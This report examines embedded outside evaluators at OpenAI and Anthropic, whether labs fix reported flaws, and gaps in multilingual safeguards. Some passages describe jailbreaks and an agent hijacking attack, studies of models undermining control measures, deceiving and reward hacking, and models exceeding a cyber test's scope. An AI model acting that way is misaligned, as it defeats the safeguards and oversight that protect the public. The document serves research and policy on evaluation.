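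The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is much harder for a reader to check. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing sensitive information.

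Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious if faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger, but withholding the information also helps Anthropic commercially, because it is valuable to competitors. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to put it together. That uncertainty makes the redactions more harmful, because outside experts who might interpret the evidence differently can't see it.

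*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of the gap between Anthropic's private and public reports. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private report, it gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

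Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. METR corrected that impression without the public seeing the underlying data. Embedded evaluation is most useful in cases like this, where the evaluator can check a specific public statement against a private number.

It is less useful when the conclusion depends on judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Readers of the November assessment still have to rely on METR's judgement for much of it.

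The terms for the embedded team at Anthropic may be better. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November documents, while EconoTimes reports that the company can redact the embedded team's findings only within preset categories. How much this helps depends on how broad those categories are. If one covers all commercially sensitive information about training, for example, Anthropic could still remove much of the evidence about how fast its research is moving.

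OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a more troubling restriction, which bars Transluce from publishing results about any model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will be able to study at least one such model. If it saw a problem similar to the Hugging Face breach, which involved AI still in development, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. Its complete findings will, however, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redaction directly to the committee, so OpenAI's managers don't always make the final decision.

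### Talking to employees

Documents often leave out what employees know, such as which warnings people ignored or which tests they rushed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Apollo's agreement allows these conversations but restricts them. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

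Apollo also can't publish information based on a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a safety monitor was off for a week, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or check the monitoring records for a gap. If OpenAI declined and the records were unclear, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

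Part of this rule seems reasonable, because employees can be wrong and an evaluator shouldn't publish a rumour as a finding. The need to involve OpenAI is harder to defend. An employee couldn't report a problem quietly, because the company would learn about the conversation, and people with the most worrying information may have the most to lose.

A dispute the month before sharpens that concern. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

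The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI can legitimately want to protect secrets even from an evaluator it works with, but a company could also use such a rule to punish employees for saying inconvenient things. Either way, employees at OpenAI now know that colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator. Clear written rules about what staff may tell METR or Apollo would help, because few people will risk their jobs to find out what is allowed.

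### Access that falls short of the pledge

OpenAI's critics mostly accept that it chose good evaluators. Mowshowitz calls them credible partners and welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. But the critics complain that Altman promised employee-like access and OpenAI is giving much less. Mowshowitz's post also covers former OpenAI safety researchers who find the conditions unacceptable.

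Von Arx says that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says its own agreement is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, which supports the critics' reading of the terms.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Neither claim contradicts the criticism, since evaluators can have deep access for one question and none for another. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early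 2027, but they haven't finalised the details.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, longer than the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice sets for most evaluations. But it begins in early December, so the team will lose some of that time to the holidays, and in the time left it has to learn how an unfamiliar company works.

Another weakness is OpenAI's power to approve Transluce's staff, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security screening makes sense for people who will handle unreleased models, and attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. It also disclosed that attackers probed its systems in May and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case.

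The company under evaluation shouldn't be the only one screening evaluators for conflicts of interest, because it could use this power to exclude a persistent critic. An outside body could do that part of the screening and leave OpenAI to check for security risks.

Transluce does have one useful protection in that it will publicly report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare what each company refused to show.

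### How independent is METR?

METR works inside both companies, so its independence matters more than any other evaluator's. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The article appeared in mid-September, a month before the terms of METR's embedding became public.

Gyges objects mainly to METR's social ties with people at AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

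The article also traces METR's funding. Gyges estimates that developers give METR free model use worth millions of dollars. The research organisation RAND also gave METR $10 million through a programme that used money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

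The funding argument seems weaker than the social one. METR has other support, including about $71 million in commitments that it said in August it had raised over six months. Money that passes through two organisations also gives a donor less control than a direct fee would. Friendships are harder to offset because they can unintentionally affect how evaluators interpret ambiguous evidence, and METR's November assessment relied on a lot of it.

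Gyges also doubts that METR is big enough. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can examine a few important questions well, but they can't monitor the whole company. Their reports are still worth having, but are best treated as answers to particular questions.

The last objection is that METR has no power to compel anything. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR knows this. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. Gyges argues that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers.

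METR has accepted parts of this criticism. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies it covered. According to a reader's comment below the report, METR also acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the exercise silently, and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

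METR's November reports are some evidence that it doesn't only say what Anthropic wants to hear. METR said that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold, and told readers how much of the evidence was missing. But the reports can't resolve the objection about power, because they show only what METR will publish while Anthropic cooperates. A harder test will come if METR finds something that would delay an important release. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December what governments could do to help, including on who pays embedded evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

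Evaluators need more than independence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that they need the right expertise and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. An embedded evaluation is especially hard to repeat, because another team would need the same access to the same internal models.

### Which harms, and whose?

The agreements focus on whether people could lose control of AI systems. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that control them, and whether anyone could tell. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developer wanted. METR's plan for assessing developers, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers alignment, control of internal agents, and the speed-up of AI research. SecureBio works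 on biological risk.

Most of these harms would fall on bystanders as well as customers. If an evaluator finds that a company's monitors would miss a dangerous agent, and the company fixes them, people everywhere are safer, whichever language they speak. This is a strong reason to start with these risks. Outsiders are also least able to study them, because the evidence is in training runs and internal use.

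The announced topics do not include medical advice, self-harm, or differences in safety between languages or countries. Transluce works on child safety elsewhere, but its pilot at OpenAI covers alignment tests. Outsiders can measure many differences between groups of users with prompts alone, but an embedded team could also show why a gap exists. It could see which languages a company's safety tests cover, how much safety training the company did in each, and whether staff already knew that a safeguard was weaker for some users.

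Transluce could start within its existing agreement by reporting which languages OpenAI's alignment tests use, since it will review the tests' scope as well as their quality. A model that behaves honestly in English tests may not do so in Bengali. Publishing a list of the languages tested would reveal few trade secrets.

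## Do companies act on what outside evaluators find?

Companies have fixed some flaws within days of hearing about them from outsiders, but for most serious findings there is no public record of a specific fix. The main evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. They gathered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, then looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had acted on them.

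### How the count works

Many of the 1,120 findings included nothing for companies to fix. The researchers kept only the 211 that were adverse, were based on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

To be counted as responding to a finding, a company had to make a specific change in proportion to the risk, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the change publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding, so a real repair that the company never explained would not count.

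| Findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings that developers' frameworks would treat as possible hazards | 211 | 19% of all 1,120 |
| Those that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of the 211 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate public response | 25 | 14% of the 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 | 86% of the 179 |
| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 | 19% of the 211 |
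| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of the 211 |

Using the developers' own frameworks is fair to the companies because it holds them to risks they have said they care about. But those frameworks focus on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a finding that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Bengali than in English might never have been included in the 211.

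The vague commitments that Stelling and colleagues criticised also make the frameworks an imprecise standard, so the researchers had to judge for themselves what was proportionate. Casper has argued for deeper access for auditors and, with many others, co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' case for more auditing.

### Repairs that nobody announces

About 14% of the serious findings in the study led to a proper repair that the company publicly attributed to the finding. The other 86% were not necessarily ignored, because the study doesn't count repairs that companies made without attributing them publicly. The result is consistent with any repair rate from about 14%, if companies publicly attributed every repair, to 100%, if they attributed about one in seven.

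Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet about repairs, since an account of one can show attackers where to look next. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out several options for disclosing an outside assessment, and the most secretive is not to reveal that it took place. Computer Weekly reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has described the government's work with developers as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before wide use. Such repairs may never be made public. A company may also fix a problem in its next model without mentioning the report that exposed it.

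Secrecy can also hide inaction, because the study draws on published reports and some evaluators need the developer's approval to publish. If a company blocked a damaging finding and then ignored it, the study would count neither the finding nor the failure to respond. The response rate for all outside findings could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for published ones.

### What companies have changed

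On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of changes they had made after government testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the American institute, CAISI, found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined these flaws with an attack on the AI itself could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The company dates the collaboration to July, so the public may have waited about two months to hear of the fix.

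From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including prototypes, in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met roughly weekly, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers.

OpenAI says the institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Late in the testing, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, which get round the safeguards on a wide range of requests. But this took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. The testers could keep going because OpenAI had switched off account bans for them.

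Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of the classifiers it uses to block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but after one universal jailbreak it redesigned the safeguard's architecture to deal with the whole class of attack. A redesign like this is better than a patch, which attackers can often get around by changing a few details.

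Work with a nonprofit also led to a change, which Anthropic describes in *Building safeguards for Claude*. Around the 2024 US election, the company and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner on Claude.ai that sent people looking for election information to sources such as TurboVote, an American voter service. The banner did little for voters in other countries or for people using Claude through another company's app.

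Outside bodies sometimes help build safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it developed a classifier to detect nuclear misuse with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and used it on real conversations. A study that starts from adverse findings could easily miss this kind of influence.

Other responses change the testing rather than the model. On 3 August 2026, the UK institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had gone beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. OpenAI publicly called for clearer procedures for reporting and escalating incidents, and said it would bring institutes, evaluators and other labs together to improve how they run risky tests. These steps could prevent another accident, but they might not count as a specific mitigation under the Belfer definition.

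These cases show that outside testing can change a product, sometimes very quickly. They are weak evidence of how often it does, because the companies chose which cases to describe. The cases also come mostly from long private collaborations, while the Belfer Center count includes academic work that may have involved no contact with the developer. Both sets of evidence are consistent with companies responding well to testers they have invited and poorly to everyone else.

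### Whether the repair works

An announced repair can also fail. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, it took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from verifying the final version. The 14% in the Belfer study may therefore include repairs that don't work, since a company can document a change in good faith without solving the problem.

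The most direct way to check whether companies act on findings is to run the same test again. One test that could be rerun comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports results for four models tested under identical conditions in July. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

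Repeating this test on later models would show whether xAI and Google had closed the gap, regardless of what they announced. It would not show whether FAR.AI's result prompted the change, but that matters less to people at risk from an attack than whether the safeguard works.

The two models that held came from the two companies with published accounts of long government testing. This suggests that the testing may have helped, but companies that spend more on safeguards may also be more willing to invite testers. "Held" is also relative, since the UK institute could still bypass every system in some way after two years of testing, even though safeguards were improving, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

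### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies would respond to evaluators more consistently if there were formal mechanisms, as there are in those industries, for giving evaluators access, responding to findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up.

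The GPT-5.5 case shows what each of these would add. OpenAI voluntarily gave the UK institute access, responded to its findings, and updated its safeguards. Formal duties would have required OpenAI to do all this by a deadline. The process broke down at verification, and a duty to verify would have obliged OpenAI to supply a working configuration for a retest. Follow-up would mean trying the jailbreak on later models in case the weakness came back.

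Such duties can exist without a power to give orders. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't force anyone to adopt its safety recommendations. But when the Department of Transportation receives one, it must by law send a formal written reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI would end most of the uncertainty about the 154 findings, because every finding would have an answer on file.

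Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a public board inspects accounting firms and keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Otherwise, the board publishes them. Under a similar rule, an AI company could keep a jailbreak confidential while fixing it, but an outside body would also judge whether the fix was good enough. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes a related proposal that evaluators send their full findings, including confidential material, to an oversight body as well as to the company.

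The comparison has limits. A car maker can often trace a fault to a particular part and replace it, but a jailbreak may have countless variants. A regulator would therefore need an agreed test to decide when a company had fixed the weakness, and AI evaluators have few such tests.

Without such procedures, a government may be able to force a fix only through broad measures. The US export order of June 2026 led to new filters on Fable 5, but only after every user had lost access to the model.

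### Who should have to prove what?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction object to outside evaluation altogether because they think it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A company may build and release what it likes unless nonprofits and public bodies, which have limited time and access, show that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators themselves say that their tests can't certify a model as safe. The objectors conclude that companies should have to demonstrate safety first, and that money spent on evaluations would do more good if spent campaigning for laws that require this.

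Whether companies must prove a model safe before releasing it matters most when tests are unreliable. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and outside evaluators catch 7 of the 10 with no false alarms. If companies may release any model not shown to be dangerous, 90 safe models and 3 dangerous ones reach the public. Now suppose companies have to prove safety, and do so for 60 of the safe models and, by mistake, 1 dangerous one. The stricter rule blocks 2 more dangerous models and 30 more safe ones. It is worth having if a dangerous release does more than 15 times as much harm as a safe release does good.

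That condition is easy to meet for a model that might help cause a catastrophe, but may not be for one whose worst fault is clumsy advice. People who disagree about the burden of proof often disagree about which kind of model they are dealing with.

The best reply to the objection is that outside evaluation can work whether or not the law requires developers to prove that their models are safe. Such a requirement would increase the need for skilled outsiders, because somebody has to judge the proof. US law, for example, requires drug makers to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it, and the regulator employs scientists to examine their evidence.

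*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* suggests a similar division of labour for AI, in which companies would supply most of the facts and outsiders would generate a small share. In June 2026 Anthropic, itself a developer, proposed a framework along these lines, under which developers would test for catastrophic risks, show how they had mitigated them, and answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results.

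This reply defends evaluation in principle better than it defends current practice. A proposal has no legal force, and only one of 211 adverse findings led to binding action, so the objectors are largely right that little happens automatically when an evaluator finds a hazard. OpenAI acted on its own tests when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Lawmakers may find it easier to require tests that already exist, and a documented failure gives them a reason to act, so the objectors have a weaker case when they say that evaluations crowd out regulation. But evaluation can give false comfort. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

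## Are safeguards weaker in some languages?

Most published tests find that safeguards are weaker in other languages than in English, but the size of the gap varies widely between models. The gap is a few percentage points in the newest large closed models, while small open-weight models still answer many harmful requests in languages such as Amharic that they would refuse in English. It tends to be widest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing models. It is also hardest to measure in those languages, partly because a model can appear safe in a test when it has misunderstood the harmful request.

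### The safety institutes' joint test

In the main government study of this question, institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The work ran up to February 2025, and the results came out in January 2026.

The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The jailbreaking prompts were attempts to make a model break its earlier instructions, such as an order to keep a password secret. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, though some languages had only part of the set. They used another AI model to assess whether each reply was relevant and avoided enabling harm. People fluent in the language then checked these assessments, and their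 judgment overrode the model's when the two differed.

The models appear in the results only as A and B. Across all languages, people accepted an average of 85.1% of model A's replies and 73.7% of model B's, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were strongest on intellectual property in most languages and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

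| Language | What the institutes found | Replies on which judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Attacks on the model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time on one model (26.3% in English) and 33% on the other (23% in English) | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Some incoherent replies, and warnings followed by partial harmful instructions | 15.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | Warnings followed by partial harmful instructions | 10.6% |
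| Farsi | In 21 cases the English reply was acceptable and the Farsi one was not | 8.9% |
| French | About 1 point from English on average, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking | 8.3% |
| Korean | Of 127 attacks where the replies differed, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | Up to 31 points between the two models in some categories | 5% or less |
| Malay | Warnings followed by partial harmful instructions | 5% or less |
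| Cantonese | No significant difference from English (no jailbreaking prompts) | 5% or less |

The Kiswahili result suggests that the model an app uses can affect a speaker's protection more than the average gap with English does. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, model A's English replies scored about 8 points lower on acceptability than its replies in its best other language, and model B's scored about 14 points lower.

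Some differences between languages are too subtle to show up in refusal rates. When a user asked how to respond to a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, the English reply advised avoiding contact and reporting the neighbour to the authorities. The Farsi reply was similar in many ways but recommended talking to the neighbour directly, which could get someone hurt.

The institutes treat the results as indicative. The results rest on a single run per language and few annotators, and both models are now far behind the frontier. The translations carried over names and legal assumptions that did not always fit. For example, the annotator for Cantonese judged replies by Canadian law, under which the copyright on one poem had expired, so a prompt meant to test copyright violation no longer did.

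### Small tests with large gaps

The joint test did not include West African languages. Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in four of them and published the results in *LSR* in March. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers.

These differences are large, but each language had only 14 prompts. If the model refused 5 of 14 requests in Igala, the true refusal rate could be from about 13% to 65%, with 95% confidence. The program that counted refusals mostly looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could miss a refusal written in Yoruba. The English requests were also blunter than those in other languages. Both choices could make the gap look wider than it is.

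*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier model in the same family, was almost equally vulnerable in English and Yoruba. But GPT-4o Mini's vulnerability score rose from 0.18 in English to 0.41 in Yoruba. Aya 101 seemed much safer in Yoruba than in English, but only because its comprehension of Yoruba was so poor.

### Has the gap narrowed?

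For large closed models, it has. The best evidence comes from *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested several generations of models in seven African languages. It used 100 prompts translated from a standard English benchmark, 100 versions adapted to African settings, and 343 new prompts about local institutions and conflicts. An AI judge sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and off-target replies, which neither helped nor refused and usually showed that the model hadn't understood. The table combines all three sets of prompts and averages the results over six of the languages.

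| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 7.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
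| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the gap in harmful answers fell from 7 points to 3.5. The translated prompts allow a cleaner comparison because the requests are the same in every language. On those, GPT-4o gave 3 harmful answers per 100 prompts in English and an average of 15 in the seven African languages. GPT-5.2 gave 1 in English and an average of 3 in the African languages. A harmful answer from GPT-5.2 was still about three times as likely in these languages as in English, but both risks had become small.

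The improvement doesn't extend to every model a company sells. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models, gave 2 harmful answers per 100 prompts in English but 58 per 100 when the prompts were translated into Yoruba. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 2 in English and 7 in Yoruba. An app that uses the cheaper model could therefore give its Yoruba-speaking users much weaker protection, and a test in English would not reveal it.

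Off-target replies make the newer models harder to assess. Claude Sonnet 5 gave harmful answers about as often in African languages as in English, but it refused far less often (63.4%, compared with 83.2% in English), and off-target replies accounted for the difference. The protection these replies provide may disappear as models learn the language. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, off-target replies to the new prompts in Amharic fell from about 50% to 27%, while harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%.

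*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from October, provides similar evidence. It contains about 2,000 prompts, half of them harmless, in each of ten African languages. Native speakers checked the translations and labelled the prompts. An AI judge then scored up to 2,500 replies per model from 0 to 100 on how well they handled the risk, which includes refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones.

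GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 and 87.8. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 32.2 and 76.0. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their reply was incoherent or incomplete, and did not count such replies as safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the replies and may have favoured Luna, which is from the same family, but that alone wouldn't explain why Luna's gap between languages was so small.

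*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows the same divide between large and small models. It examined replies that models gave, without calling a tool, to harmful requests in Lao and Haitian Creole. Four closed models refused in all 426 of their audited replies. Qwen-2.5-3B, a very small model, refused only about a fifth of the time, and most of its other replies showed that it had misunderstood the request or couldn't answer in the language.

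None of these benchmarks covers the newest flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and system cards rarely break down safety results by language. The trend suggests that these models' safeguards differ little across widely spoken languages, but nobody has published a test of this.

### Missing the harm or failing to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, the reply doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked inside three small open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) to distinguish the two cases.

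They first measured the gap in 23 languages, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten best-represented languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the six with the least text. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one.

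Aziz and colleagues then looked for an internal signal of harm. Let *h*(*x*) be a model's activations as it processes a prompt *x*. They averaged these activations over harmful prompts in the ten best-represented languages and subtracted the average for harmless prompts. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v* that points from harmless towards harmful. A prompt's harmfulness score is *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*, which measures how far its activations lie in that direction.

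This score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in low-resource languages, which suggests the models could recognise harm there. In most languages, a random harmful prompt had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one, and even the weakest results were far better than guessing. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in other languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

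As an invented example, suppose harmful prompts in English score about 10, harmless ones score about 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful prompts in Yoruba score about 2 and harmless ones about 0, the scores still differ, but the model refuses neither. Lowering the threshold to 1 for Yoruba would fix the problem without training the model further to recognize harm.

Aziz and colleagues tried a repair based on this principle. They trained a simple classifier on the internal signal, then adjusted it for each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. When the classifier flagged a prompt, their method strengthened the signal. Average refusal rates in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests, but only from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

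This is encouraging for languages that developers have neglected, because a few native speakers could write 64 examples in a day. The local examples were essential for Llama, whose refusals became less accurate when the method used only data from well-represented languages. But even after the repair, the models failed to refuse about a third of harmful requests, for reasons that differed by model. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were prompts the classifier missed, while about two-thirds of Qwen's were prompts the classifier flagged and the model answered anyway, which better calibration would not fix.

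The results of another experiment are less hopeful. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English harm signal remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Let *r*_en be the average activations for harmful English prompts minus those for harmless ones, and *r*_ℓ the same difference in another language. The share that remains is (*r*_en · *r*_ℓ) / (*r*_en · *r*_en), which would be 20% in the invented Yoruba example. For translated prompts, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Swahili in Llama.

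The two findings are partly compatible, since a weak signal can still rank prompts correctly. But the share was negative in six of the twelve combinations, including Amharic in Llama, meaning harmful prompts moved slightly away from the English direction. That is harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' result, which separated harmful from harmless Amharic prompts in a version of Llama. The experiments used different prompts and mostly different layers, and one derived its direction from ten languages while the other used only English. Oppong and colleagues didn't check whether the models refused.

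Evidence from a larger model supports the idea that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) traces refusals in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. In this model, the internal change that produces a refusal is almost entirely unrelated to the direction that registers harm. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading closed model, and doing one would require white-box access.

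A developer should find out which step fails before choosing a fix. If the model detects the harm, a small set of local examples may be enough to make it refuse more reliably. If it doesn't, the developer needs to train it on much more text in that language.

### Judges that make mistakes too

Most benchmarks use an AI model to grade replies because paying people to read them all would be too expensive. The grading model may be weak in the same languages as the model being tested.

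In the joint test, human annotators found 81 of 400 Japanese replies from one model unacceptable. The judge caught 41 of them, so it would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30 unacceptable replies. It never rejected a reply that the humans accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. The most common mistake across languages was accepting a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

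Errors like these can hide a gap or reverse it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests in both English and Japanese. If the judge misses 5% of the harmful answers in English and 50% in Japanese, the measured rates are 19% and 10%, and Japanese appears much safer.

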